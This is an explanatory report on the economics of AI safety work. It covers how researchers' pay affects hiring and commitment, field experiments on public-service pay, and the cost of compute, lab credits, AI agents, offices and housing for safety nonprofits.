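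Much of the disagreement comes from the phrase "talent constrained", which can mean that nobody else could do the work at any salary, or only that too few suitable people apply at the salary on offer. The second meaning fits almost any employer that wants to grow. Only the first implies that more money for pay would be wasted, and vacancies alone can't show that it's true.

A drop in vacancies after a pay rise also doesn't prove that higher pay attracted more people. Suppose a nonprofit has $12 million a year for salaries and pays each researcher $300,000. It can afford 40 researchers, but only 30 suitable people will come, so 10 posts stay empty. If it raises pay to $400,000, the same budget covers only 30 posts, and the vacancies disappear even if nobody new applies. The nonprofit then spends $3 million more a year on the same 30 people.

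A post can also stay empty because recruitment is slow, even when there are enough candidates. An organisation that hires 12 people a year and takes eight months to fill each post will have about eight posts open at any time (12 × 8/12). If it took three months, it would have about three open, with the same candidates and the same pay. A long list of openings may therefore mean only that an organisation is growing and takes a long time to fill each post.

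A high hiring standard has a similar effect. Some organisations would rather leave a post empty than risk hiring the wrong person, and this can be reasonable. Suppose a good hire is worth $500,000 a year more than they cost and a bad one does $1 million of damage, mostly by taking up supervisors' time. The organisation should then hire a candidate only if the chance of a good outcome is above two-thirds. Offering the candidate a higher salary doesn't change that chance, but a longer trial or a supervisor with time to correct mistakes might. Higher pay helps only if it attracts people who are more likely to meet the standard, and field experiments in other occupations offer some evidence on whether it does.

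But an organisation also needs to count the cost of leaving a post empty. METR disclosed in August 2026 that a stolen access key had been used to spend roughly $600,000 in credits over three weeks before anyone noticed, as *METR DFIR Role*, a critical blog post, points out (Ottenheimer, 2026). That is more than the highest salary METR advertises for a head of information security. Nobody can know whether such a person would have prevented the loss, but an organisation that compares candidates only with an ideal hire, and never with having nobody in the post, will leave posts open too long.

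The simplest way to settle the dispute would be to count how many job offers candidates decline. If most candidates decline a nonprofit's offer for a better-paid job, pay is a constraint. If nearly all accept and the nonprofit rejects 98% of applicants, the constraint is the hiring standard, the selection process or the supply of mentors. Safety nonprofits don't seem to publish these numbers, though each must know its own.

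### No measured elasticity

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how much the supply of AI safety researchers responds to pay, but METR's figures allow a rough calculation. Its staff grew by about 75% between 2024 and August 2026, while its advertised pay for engineers rose by 31%. On a supply curve with constant elasticity, the elasticity would be ln(1.75)/ln(1.31), or about 2.1. If all of METR's salaries rose in line with the advertised range, 58% of its extra salary spending went to more staff.

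That 2.1 isn't a supply elasticity, because the supply curve moved as well. Labs raised their pay over the same two years, so METR might have needed part of the 31% just to keep the staff it had, which makes supply look less responsive than it is. Fellowships were also training many more people and public concern about AI was growing, so METR could probably have hired some additional staff without any raise. That makes supply look more responsive than it is. There is no good way to tell which effect was larger, so METR's true elasticity could be well above or well below 2.1.

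A useful estimate of how pay affects the number of applicants would require pay to change for reasons unrelated to how many people want the job. A large fellowship could randomly assign potential applicants to groups offered different stipends, then compare how many in each group apply and how many meet its standard. That would measure how juniors respond, but the field already has plenty of them. An experiment with senior researchers would be far more valuable but much harder to run, since an organisation may hire only a few in a year and they are likely to compare offers.

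## Whether higher pay changes who applies

Higher salaries can change who applies to safety organisations as well as how many people do. Some people in the field worry that better pay attracts candidates who care more about money and less about reducing risks from AI. An organisation could then fill all its posts and still do less useful work. Others worry that low salaries keep out committed people who can't afford to take the job.

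### Low pay as a test of commitment

If a nonprofit pays $200,000 and a candidate could earn $300,000 elsewhere, the candidate will accept only if the nonprofit's work, or something else about the job, is worth at least $100,000 a year to them. At a salary of $300,000, someone who is indifferent to the work might also accept. Economists call this screening, where an employer sets a condition that the people it wants are more willing than others to accept.

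Commitment matters in research because managers can't check every decision. Researchers largely choose their own questions, and one who cares little about AI risk may prefer questions that are fun or good for their career. Such researchers also often hire people like themselves, so an organisation could slowly drift from its purpose.

But accepting the same salary shows more commitment from some people than from others. A lab researcher who gives up $1 million a year for a $200,000 job must value the job's other features at $800,000 a year or more. A graduate whose best alternative pays $80,000 gets a large raise from the same job, so accepting it is no evidence of commitment. Low pay is therefore a demanding test only for senior researchers, who are scarce in a field with plenty of junior ones.

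Low pay also excludes people for reasons unrelated to commitment. Two researchers may care equally about AI risk, but one has student loans and two children while the other has savings and a well-paid spouse. Only the second can easily live on the lower salary. People who accept low pay may be generous without being interested in AI. Someone who has spent a career in conventional charities might happily work for $100,000 and still think the danger from AI is exaggerated.

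### The debate during the boom of 2022

People in effective altruism, the movement behind much of the funding for AI safety, argued in 2022 about whether higher pay changes who applies. The FTX Future Fund had just opened, and organisations could suddenly afford higher salaries. One new scholarship offered young people $50,000 with no conditions. Members of the movement reported that strangers online were advising each other to fake interest in its causes to get grants.

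Those who wanted restraint worried mainly about salaries above roughly $150,000, or more than a fifth above the market rate. Some also feared that organisations would set pay by how valuable people's work was, even when those people would have accepted much less. In that case the extra money raises salaries without adding staff.

Supporters of higher pay thought that effective altruists respond to money much as other people do, and that the extra work would be worth far more than the extra salaries. They suggested testing for commitment directly, for example by checking whether candidates can criticise their own favourite projects. Critics replied that accepting a pay cut is hard to fake, while candidates can learn what to say in such a test.

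*Considerations on Compensation*, a software engineer's post on LessWrong (a forum popular with AI safety researchers), lists the people whom market-rate pay might attract. One group already supports the cause but works elsewhere and donates. Some of them want children or a house near a Bay Area office, which is difficult on a typical nonprofit salary. Others fear that they couldn't easily return to a well-paid technology job after years at a nonprofit, a loss that could be larger than the pay cut. High salaries might also get engineers talking, which could reach people who have never heard of the cause. The engineer thought this could work much better than recruiting from the small group of existing supporters.

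The engineer expected higher pay to have no effect on people who know the arguments about AI and find them unconvincing, but that seems doubtful. Someone unconvinced has no reason to take a pay cut but might well accept the job at the market rate, as the advocates of restraint feared. The engineer did concede in the post that some applicants might pretend to share an organisation's goals.

The boom ended when FTX went bankrupt that November. The Future Fund's staff resigned and warned that the fund probably couldn't pay many of the grants it had promised. Neither side of the debate had collected data on who applied at which salary, and much less money was soon available. The collapse supported the engineer's point that people who take a pay cut have less to fall back on if circumstances change. Someone who had left a technology company for an FTX-funded project at half the salary could have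 ended up with no job and few savings.

### Pay and motivation in three field experiments

Governments and charities in poorer countries have the same worry about public service jobs, and economists have tested it there. *Strengthening State Capabilities* (Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi, 2013) studies a 2011 drive by the Mexican government to hire 350 people to work in 167 of its most marginalised municipalities. The recruits would find out what public services each community lacked. The government advertised at 106 sites, which were randomly assigned a monthly salary of either 5,000 pesos (about $500) or 3,750 pesos.

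The 2,254 candidates took a three-hour exam with an IQ test, a personality questionnaire and a standard questionnaire on motivation for public service. Candidates at the sites offering the higher salary had earned about 820 pesos a month more in their last job, and scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on the IQ test and 0.09 higher on motivation. They were no less likely to have volunteered in the past year, but were about 10 percentage points less likely to have done charity work. Overall, the higher salary attracted more capable candidates on average without clearly reducing their motivation.

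Dal Bó and colleagues explain that this result depends on the population. If ability and motivation are unrelated, higher pay should lower the average motivation of applicants, because it attracts people who wouldn't have applied for the work alone. Higher pay can raise both average ability and average motivation if more motivated people also tend to be more able, and their ability gives them better job options that outweigh their extra motivation. These people apply only at the higher salary.

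The higher salary also made it easier to fill posts. Of the candidates selected for a job, 43% took it at the lower salary and 58% at the higher one. Most of the difference arose because, at the higher salary, there were fewer candidates whom the government couldn't reach some weeks after the exam, perhaps because they had lost interest. Outright refusals hardly changed. The better-paid sites also had 26% more applicants, though that difference could be due to chance. Together the two effects mean a 33% raise brings in 71% more recruits (1.263 × 1.352 = 1.71), a supply elasticity of about 2.15. Dal Bó and colleagues expect the effect to shrink when competing employers raise their wages too, as would happen in AI safety if donors paid for raises at many nonprofits at once.

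Pay mattered most when the job was far from home. Among candidates the government reached, about 80% accepted a job within 100 kilometres of home at either salary. For jobs more than 200 kilometres away, about 80% accepted at the higher salary but only 25% at the lower one. This fits the argument that low pay often excludes people because of their circumstances. A researcher who would have to move a family to Berkeley is in a similar position to the candidates offered distant jobs.

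In *Financial Incentives as Signals*, Deserranno (2019) found nearly the opposite in Uganda. The charity BRAC was recruiting women as part-time health promoters, who visit households, give health advice and earn money by selling products such as soap and pain relievers. According to J-PAL's *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda*, BRAC gave leaflets to 4,863 women. For the same job, some leaflets promised earnings of "up to" 200,000 shillings a month (about $59), some "up to" 30,000, and some "at least" 7,000.

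The highest advertised earnings attracted about three applicants per vacancy, compared with two for the lowest. But women who had volunteered in health care were less likely to apply when the advertised earnings were high. BRAC also showed the leaflets to a separate group of 6,845 women, solely to learn what they thought of the job. At the lowest figure, 40% saw it as mainly a way to make money, and at the highest, 47% did. Recruits hired with the highest figure did fewer checks on mothers and babies, a central part of the job. They were also 14 percentage points more likely to quit within two years, which implies a rate of about 33% compared with 19%.

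The Zambian government had the same worry in 2010, when it created a new civil service post for rural health workers. *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2020) compares two recruitment posters, each used in 24 districts. One emphasised serving the community, and the other emphasised the chance to become a nurse or clinical officer. Neither mentioned pay. All the hires then trained together for a year and learned about the same career prospects, so any later difference in their work should come from who had applied.

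The career poster attracted applicants with better exam results. They seemed somewhat less devoted to their communities on average, though this difference could be due to chance. The gap was among the weaker applicants. The government mostly hired the strongest, who were equally devoted whichever poster had attracted them. Those hired through the career poster made 29% more household visits and held twice as many community meetings. In the areas they served, the share of young children who were underweight fell by 25%.

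Ashraf and colleagues explain this by applicants' other job options. A very able person can earn more elsewhere, so if they apply for a rural health job, they probably care about the work. Better career prospects attract some less devoted people of middling ability, but an employer that picks the most able applicants mostly avoids hiring them, and it also gains a few excellent people who would not otherwise have applied.

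### Why the results differ

The three experiments differed in what they offered and in how the employer chose among applicants.

| | Mexico | Uganda | Zambia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between offers | 33% higher salary | Advertised earnings up to 29 times higher | More emphasis on promotion, same pay |
| Applicants per post | About 6 | 2 to 3 | About 7 |
| Choice of hires | Random among those who passed an IQ test | One officer, after interviews | A panel that favoured good exam results |

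With two or three applicants per post, BRAC could do little to avoid the less committed ones. Safety organisations often have hundreds of applicants for a job, so in this respect they are more like Zambia's government. But the Zambian panels could compare exam results, and no exam measures whether someone will choose good research questions. A nonprofit that can't recognise its best applicants will hire people closer to the average, and higher pay may lower the average applicant's commitment.

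The women in Uganda also knew little about the job and used the pay to guess what it involved. People who already work on AI safety know what METR does, and a higher salary won't make them think it is a business. An engineer from outside the field might think so after seeing a salary of $500,000. A job advertisement that clearly describes the purpose of the work should reduce this problem at almost no cost.

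The higher turnover in Uganda may have come more from disappointment than from weak motivation. Ashraf and colleagues note that, in Deserranno's data, promoters who earned less than they had expected were 14 percentage points more likely to quit, about the same as the gap in quit rates between the highest and lowest advertised figures. A woman who joined for "up to" 200,000 shillings and made a small fraction of that had a good reason to leave, however much she cared about public health. A nonprofit that pays the salary it advertises would avoid this problem. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence against high pay than it seems, though it still shows that some socially motivated women didn't apply.

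### Choosing between $300,000 and $1 million

These applicants were in a different position from an AI researcher with an offer from a frontier lab. Just over half of the Zambians with the required education had no paid work, and only 14% of the Mexican candidates had a job when they applied. Many were choosing between a decent job and no job. A researcher choosing between $300,000 at a nonprofit and $1 million at a lab will live comfortably either way, and may choose the lab despite caring about AI risk.

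The effect of a raise also depends on how the new salary compares with what candidates could earn elsewhere. One of the two Mexican salaries was below the 4,276 pesos that candidates had earned on average in their last job, and the other was above it. A nonprofit that raises its pay from $300,000 to $400,000 also offers a 33% increase, but it still pays only 40% of what the lab does. Applying the Mexican elasticity to lab researchers would therefore be a mistake.

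Even so, a salary needn't exceed a person's previous pay to attract them. The better-paid Mexican sites had about twice as many applicants who had previously earned more than 5,500 pesos, even though the job paid only 5,000. Most candidates were out of work when they applied, so their other options probably paid less than their old jobs. The closest equivalent in AI safety would be someone who has already left a lab, or plans to leave anyway.

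Raising a nonprofit salary from $300,000 to $400,000 weakens the test of commitment much more for some applicants than for others. A lab researcher who could earn $1 million gives up $700,000 a year at the old salary and $600,000 at the new one. Either is strong evidence that the person wants to do the work. An ordinary software engineer who could earn $350,000 elsewhere goes from losing $50,000 a year to gaining $50,000. After the raise, the nonprofit should check the motives of applicants from ordinary technology companies more carefully, but it has little reason to become more suspicious of people who leave the labs.

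Scott Stern's 2004 study of scientists' pay concerns people more like AI researchers. He compared the job offers that biologists received after their doctorates and found that employers who let scientists pursue and publish their own research offered lower pay. This difference appeared only when he compared offers to the same person, because the best scientists tend to get both more freedom and more money, which hides it in comparisons between people.

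Stern's result suggests that nonprofits can recruit researchers for less than the labs pay if they offer freedom that the labs don't. It also weakens the case for using low pay to test commitment to the mission. A scientist may accept a lower salary in order to publish, build a reputation and move on to a better job, which is a real sacrifice but not necessarily one made for the employer's mission.

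### Screening at Anthropic

The problem is extreme at frontier labs, because their shares can make employees rich. *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (Axios, August 2026) cited an unnamed source who said that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was concerned about recruits who come for the money and not the mission. This is thin evidence, since it comes from one person and doesn't indicate how many recruits Amodei had in mind.

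A year earlier Amodei had sounded more confident. When Meta was making its enormous offers, he said on a podcast that many of Anthropic's staff had turned them down and that some wouldn't even talk to Mark Zuckerberg (Fortune, 2025). Those refusals suggest commitment, but the staff also owned shares in a fast-growing company, and some may have expected to earn more by staying.

Anthropic tests for commitment in an interview about its culture. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), one applicant had to say how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. Another person wrote on an anonymous website that they had honestly answered that they wouldn't be happy, and that the interviewer didn't seem to like this. Because the desired answer is obvious, the question may reject honest people who would have behaved well and admit others who have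 prepared a better answer. *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reports that some candidates spend more than $4,000 on private interview coaching.

An invented example shows how much the quality of the interview matters. Suppose 100 able people might work for a nonprofit, and half of them are committed to its mission. At a salary of $200,000, 20 of the committed people and 5 of the others would accept a job. At $400,000, 40 of the committed people and 30 of the others would. A good interview rejects 80% of the uncommitted people and mistakenly rejects 10% of the committed ones. If applicants are coached, it rejects only 40% of the uncommitted people.

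| Salary and interview | Committed | Uncommitted | Share committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000, no interview | 20 | 5 | 80% |
| $400,000, no interview | 40 | 30 | 57% |
| $400,000, good interview | 36 | 6 | 86% |
| $400,000, interview after coaching | 36 | 18 | 67% |

With a good interview, the higher salary raises both the number and the share of committed people the nonprofit hires. If coaching has made the interview unreliable, the choice of salary depends on how many people the nonprofit needs. It might prefer the lower salary of $200,000 if it has ten posts to fill, but it can't fill 40 at that salary. Work trials and references from earlier colleagues are harder to rehearse than an interview, so they probably make higher pay safer.

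Paying employees in shares also gives them a financial reason to change their views after they join. Someone who owns millions of dollars of Anthropic stock loses money if the company delays a product for safety reasons, however sincere they were at the start. A METR researcher paid $400,000 in cash loses no money by publishing a result that embarrasses a lab. High nonprofit salaries may attract some of the wrong people, but they create less of this incentive.

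### People who stay out of the labs

Some people won't join a lab even though it would pay much more. Bharat Chandar and Kevin Frazier, academics at Stanford and the University of Texas, explain their decision in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (2026). They worry that as professors and students leave for the labs, society will lose the expertise it needs to govern what the labs build. Their example shows that committed people don't always choose the employer with the largest safety team, though we can't tell how common such decisions are from two people who chose to write about theirs.

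The labs' other advantages may be harder for nonprofits to match than their pay. Chandar and Frazier point out that lab researchers can use models months ahead of the public ones, and that the median OpenAI researcher gets the equivalent of 3.1 days of work from AI agents for every day of human labour. Axios found that top researchers care about computing power and the freedom to choose their own approach. Nonprofits can offer that freedom cheaply, but another $100,000 in salary won't win over a researcher who turns a nonprofit down because it has too few chips.

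## The price of compute and office space

Unlike senior researchers, chips are usually available to a nonprofit that pays enough. Safety groups either rent chips by the hour from a cloud company or pay a developer for each use of its model, and the price depends on which they choose.

Renting compute suits groups that train models or study what goes on inside them. They can do this only with models they built themselves or open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. To study a closed model such as Claude, outsiders generally must pay its developer per token, a piece of text that is often shorter than a word.

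### Renting chips by the hour

Nvidia's H100 chip, released in 2022, has the longest price record. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* includes two series for it, both in dollars per chip-hour.

| Period | One-year contract | Composite index |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $2.65–3.30 | $6.62 |
| Last quarter of 2024 | $1.90–2.10 | $3.91 |
| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 | $2.84 |
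| March 2026 | $2.00–2.70 | $2.80 |

The contract price, measured at the midpoint, rose 38% between October and March, while the composite index fell slightly. The composite averages prices from many sellers and gives the biggest cloud companies the most weight. Two safety groups renting the same chip could therefore have faced very different rates of inflation that winter.

Prices also reflect only part of the shortage. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) explains that companies renting out chips on demand, without a long contract, usually set a fixed price and seldom change it. When demand jumps, they run out of chips before they raise the price. On-demand H100s were sold out from February 2026, and half the providers that SemiAnalysis asked for a cluster of 64 chips had none available. A small nonprofit that rents chips only when it has an experiment to run would have experienced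 the shortage mainly as a delay.

Prices stayed high into the autumn. On the trading platform Ornn, the rental price of an H100 rose from $2.69 to $3.28 an hour in the month to September 7, according to 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. The cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand H100 price from $3.85 to $4.50 on October 1 and its prices for newer chips by about 20%, as 钛媒体's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%* reports. List prices can be well above what customers pay. In mid-October the median advertised price was $3.53, but transactions averaged about $2.74, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

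By November 28 an H100 cost $2.95 an hour, while the newer B200 and B300 cost $9.52 and $10.85, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). These autumn figures come from several indexes with different methods, so they aren't directly comparable with those in the table, but they suggest that H100s were no cheaper than in the spring.

A B200 costs 3.2 times as much per hour as an H100, but it is cheaper for any job it finishes more than 3.2 times as fast. Average prices are therefore misleading when the mix of chips changes. Sarı found in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* that the median advertised price of the newest generation rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, partly because more powerful chips joined the group. Prices for chips released from 2020 to 2023 rose by only 19%, from $1.35 to $1.60, and older chips became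 40% cheaper.

Compute prices may now be starting to fall. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus in recent weeks. The EconoTimes figures for late November only partly support this, since B300 prices fell by 5.7% in a week while those of the other three Nvidia chips rose. A nonprofit that signed a one-year contract this autumn may regret it, but so would one that had waited after October 2025 for H100 prices to keep falling.

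### Cheaper abilities and more expensive models

The price of a chip-hour is a poor guide to what a group pays to use models. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) calculated the cost of running three standard tests, in science, mathematics and programming, on models available between April 2024 and November 2025, by multiplying the number of tokens each model used by the price per token. It estimated that the cost of achieving a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Better algorithms account for a factor of about 3, and cheaper hardware and competition between developers for much of the rest.

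Over the same period, the cost of running the best models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. Newer models were often larger and used many more tokens to "reason" before answering. In an extreme case from 2024, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model on a set of puzzles.

Suppose a safety group spends $50,000 on compute for a project and wants to repeat the project a year later. For the chip rental, the table uses the rise in the price of one-year H100 contracts from early 2025 to March 2026, about 21%.

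| What the group buys again | Cost a year later |
|---|---|
| The same number of H100 hours | $60,000 |
| Answers as good as the first year's | $5,000–10,000 |
| The same tests on the newest model | $150,000–900,000 |

All three are reasonable measures of "the price of compute". A donor who hears that AI is getting cheaper may be thinking of the second, but METR has to pay the third.

The exact rates are uncertain. Epoch AI earlier found that the price of a given ability fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test. Gundlach and colleagues attribute their lower figures partly to counting the extra tokens that reasoning models use and to leaving out the unusually fast declines of the first years. Their own estimates also vary a lot. On the science test, the cost of reaching the highest scores fell by a factor of 31 a year, and the cost of reaching the lowest fell by a factor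 of only 1.7.

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) instead tracks the price per token of cheap, mid-range and flagship models. Prices of cheap models halved about every 1.1 years, a fall of 47% a year, while flagship prices had almost no trend. The fall for cheap models is slower than in Gundlach and colleagues' data because cheap models in 2026 are much better than those in 2024, and price per token does not account for the improvement.

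Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that any given ability soon becomes much cheaper to use. Some people instead expect the high cost of using new models to last, because developers increasingly improve results by letting models think for longer. If Epoch AI is right, a researcher who develops methods on mid-range models can save most of the money by waiting a year. But METR has to buy when prices are highest, because its test results are worth far less after a model has been in public use for a year.

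Open-weight models are cheaper for work that doesn't depend on a particular closed model. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* estimates that the cheapest suitable one costs about a fifth as much per task as a comparable closed model. Running it on rented chips lowers the cost to $0.12 to $0.35 per million output tokens if the chips are never idle. A small group whose chips are busy a quarter of the time would pay four times as much, or $0.48 to $1.40.

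### A small buyer in a huge market

Safety groups have practically no influence on any of these prices. *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) reports that companies signed $1.3 trillion of data centre leases between January and mid-October 2026. If those leases run for 15 years on average, they come to about $87 billion a year. Coefficient Giving's technical safety team granted $140 million in 2025, which would be 0.16% of that annual amount even if all of it had gone on compute.

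With the same illustrative elasticities as before (0.2 for total supply and 0.5 for other buyers' demand), a buyer with 0.16% of the market faces a residual supply elasticity of about 430. If it doubled its budget, the price would rise by 0.16%. Setting the total supply elasticity to zero, which may be closer to the truth when every cluster is booked, raises this only to 0.22%. The 0.16% market share is also too high, because a data centre lease usually doesn't include the chips, which cost much more.

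The 38% rise in H100 contract prices therefore came from outside the AI safety field. SemiAnalysis attributes it to a surge in use of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own), new funding for AI companies, and memory chips that cost four to five times as much as a year earlier. The large labs also renewed their contracts for old H100s, so those chips did not return to the market.

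More computing capacity is coming, but demand has so far kept up with supply. The capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, but H100 prices still rose.

A safety group renting 64 H100s around the clock would have paid $953,000 a year at the October 2025 contract price and $1,318,000 at the March 2026 price. The $364,000 difference is close to the midpoint salary METR advertises for a researcher. To cover it from a fixed budget, the group would have had to give up a post or return 18 of the chips.

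Safety groups buy too little compute to raise its price much, so almost all of the extra money they spend on it buys more compute. The limit is how much of it a group can use.

### Free credits and public computers

Safety groups get some compute for free. METR accepts free access to the labs' models, and OpenAI's Researcher Access Program has offered outside researchers up to $1,000 in credits. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, has run a cluster of chips that safety researchers could use for free.

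Labs can afford to be generous with credits. *SemiAnalysis最新访谈*, 张's Chinese summary of a mid-2026 interview with SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel, puts Anthropic's gross margin above 70%. If that margin applies to credits, $1 million in credits costs Anthropic less than $300,000 to provide. The true cost is higher when its chips are fully booked, because serving a nonprofit then means turning away a paying customer.

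The credits can also be worth less than $1 million to the nonprofit. They pay only for the donor's models, so they can't cover a salary or a comparison with a competitor's product. If the nonprofit would have bought only $400,000 of usage with its own money, the gift is worth between $400,000 and $1 million to it.

Credits make it harder for a research group to be independent. A group that tests a lab's models with that lab's credits needs the lab's goodwill to continue, so it may hesitate to publish something embarrassing even if nobody threatens it. Researchers may also drift towards studying whichever model is free to use. A developer can usually see how outsiders use its service, so it may learn about a test before the results are out. Paying full price solves only the first two of these problems, because the group still needs an account with the developer.

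Relying on free credits is also a financial risk. Suppose a nonprofit spends $5 million a year and uses another $1 million of free credits from a lab. If the lab withdraws the credits, the nonprofit has to raise 20% more money or stop the work that depends on them, and donors may have had little warning from its published accounts.

Public computers avoid the conflict of interest. In 2024, the US National Science Foundation started a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers time on supercomputers and donated cloud services. Britain's AI Research Resource includes Isambard-AI, a machine in Bristol with more than 5,000 Nvidia chips. These schemes mostly serve academics, and time on a public supercomputer doesn't give access to the weights of a closed model.

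Applying also takes time. At $2.95 an hour, 10,000 H100 hours are worth about $30,000. METR's midpoint salary of $394,000 comes to about $513,000 a year with payroll taxes and benefits at the usual 30%, so two weeks of that researcher's time cost nearly $20,000. An application that takes two weeks and has a 50% chance of success would therefore lose money on average. Applying would be worthwhile for a doctoral student on a small stipend who was seeking ten times as many hours.

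### AI agents in place of staff

Until recently, a safety group bought compute for experiments and hired people to design them. AI agents can now do some of the people's work, so a nonprofit that can't hire another researcher at a reasonable salary may be able to pay to run agents instead.

The best-documented example comes from cryptography. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview found a weakness in HAWK, a proposed US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers couldn't forge. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years. The model read the existing research, and several copies then worked on ideas together. One copy dropped the decisive idea too early, but another made it work. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a key from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million.

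The work took about 60 hours and roughly $100,000 in usage costs. One researcher, not a specialist in this kind of cryptography, worked alongside the model for a week and mostly gave advice on organising the project. At $513,000 a year, that week is worth about $10,000, which brings the total to about $110,000, enough to pay a METR researcher for about 11 weeks.

The agents cost about $1,670 an hour, while a researcher who works 2,000 hours a year costs about $256 an hour. The agents were worth the money only because they did in 60 hours something that a single researcher would probably not have done in 11 weeks. Nobody knows how many hours the experts had already spent on HAWK, so nobody can say how much human work the $100,000 replaced.

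The comparison leaves out several costs:

- Someone has to check the result. That was fairly easy for HAWK because anyone can run the attack and see whether it recovers the key. The same model also improved an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used encryption method of its type, for another $100,000 or so. Two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right, which adds about $85,000 at METR's rates.
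- Anthropic wrote about its strongest results. The average cost of a success also has to include the attempts that led nowhere, and Anthropic gave no total for those.
- The researchers had to set up the agents and sometimes push them. In the AES project the model at first insisted that no improvement was possible, and it needed several messages before it looked for new ideas.
- The $100,000 is the price a customer would pay, and an outside group would also need access to a model this good.

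HAWK was also well suited to an AI agent. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, points out that the attack extended well-known tools and needed no fundamentally new mathematics. Much safety research has no test of success as clear as recovering a key. If an agent reports that a model has no hidden goals, for example, no comparable test would prove it right. Agents will probably replace staff most easily in work such as writing test software or repeating experiments, and least easily in deciding which results to trust.

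In November 2025, SemiAnalysis's 90 staff were using AI at a rate of less than $100,000 a year. By mid-2026 the rate was $11 million a year, about $122,000 per person and more than a third of the combined cost of staff and AI. Patel said that a new model may need a quarter as many tokens for the same task, so spending drops for about a week after each upgrade, then climbs again as employees find things to do that the old model couldn't manage. The increase comes almost entirely from quantity, since the firm is buying far more AI work and paying less for each piece.

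SemiAnalysis's business is writing about AI, so it probably uses AI much more than most employers do. A safety nonprofit with 20 staff would need $2.4 million a year to spend at the same rate. Whether that is good value depends on how much of the agents' output the staff have time to check. If the price of a given ability keeps falling by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, an attack like the one on HAWK would cost $10,000 to $20,000 in late July 2027. But paying two people to spend a month checking a result would cost as much as it does now, or more if salaries rise. Agents could then worsen the shortage of senior people, as the hiring managers MATS Research interviewed expected.

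### Office rents and shared offices

Offices are a much smaller expense. More than a third of San Francisco's office space was empty at the end of 2024, after many technology companies switched to remote work. Landlords were then asking for about $70 per square foot a year. At 150 square feet per person, that is $10,500 a year for a desk, or 2% of what a METR researcher costs.

AI companies have taken over some of the space that others left. OpenAI moved into buildings that Uber had leased, and Anthropic into Slack's old headquarters. Both have grown a lot since, so rents have probably risen, especially in the best buildings. But so much space was already empty that higher rents should have affected a nonprofit willing to accept a plainer building less than the labs' competition for staff did. Central London had far less spare space at the time, with under a tenth of its offices vacant. Good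 space in the City, the financial district, cost around £80 per square foot a year, or £8,000 per desk at the tighter British norm of about 100 square feet.

Many safety groups use shared offices instead of leasing their own. Two of these, Constellation and FAR.Labs (run by FAR.AI), are in Berkeley. The London Initiative for Safe AI, in the Shoreditch area, has housed training programmes and research groups such as Apollo Research. The nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure has turned a former inn in Berkeley into Lighthaven, a campus mainly for conferences and workshops.

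Sharing an office can be cheaper for a growing group even at the same price per desk. A team of 10 that expects to double might have to lease room for 20, and would pay $105,000 a year for the 10 extra desks until it fills them. In a shared office, it can add desks as it hires. It also gets informal contact with other researchers, which may be the main reason people want to be there.

Shared offices make costs harder to measure. If a donor pays the office directly and the tenants get cheap desks, the tenants' accounts understate the cost of their work. When the subsidy ends, their reported costs jump even if rents haven't changed.

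Shared offices for safety researchers are the only kind of premises that safety donors could plausibly make more expensive. Grants that double the number of safety researchers in Berkeley would not noticeably affect the city's office market, but they could fill Constellation and FAR.Labs. A group that finds both full can rent an ordinary office nearby, so it should pay no more extra for a shared office than working alongside other researchers is worth to it. Rising local rents don't affect Lightcone's costs at Lighthaven, because it bought the site with borrowed money and pays interest instead of rent. However, it still owes that interest in a year when donations or bookings collapse.

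Food can cost an office almost as much as rent. METR provides catered lunch and dinner. If each meal costs $20 and people come in 230 days a year, food adds $9,200 per person a year.

### Housing costs

Rent affects a nonprofit's budget mostly through what its employees pay for housing. An organisation with 20 staff that spends $8 million a year, roughly METR's size in 2024, would pay $210,000 for its office at San Francisco's 2024 rents, or 2.6% of its budget. Suppose each employee pays $3,500 a month for an apartment, and rents for both offices and homes rise by 30%.

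An employee then needs another $12,600 a year for housing. If they lose 40% of any raise to taxes, the employer has to pay $21,000 more to leave them as well off as before.

| Response to a 30% rise in rents | Extra cost a year | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|
| Higher office rent only | $63,000 | 0.8% |
| Office rent, and raises for 7 staff who have just moved | $210,000 | 2.6% |
| Office rent, and raises for all 20 staff | $483,000 | 6.0% |

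The last row is probably too high for the first few years, because some employees own their homes, and San Francisco and Berkeley both limit rent increases for existing tenants in many older buildings. New recruits who have to find an apartment pay the full increase, so expensive housing makes hiring harder before it makes people leave. Once new recruits negotiate higher salaries, their colleagues may ask for the same.

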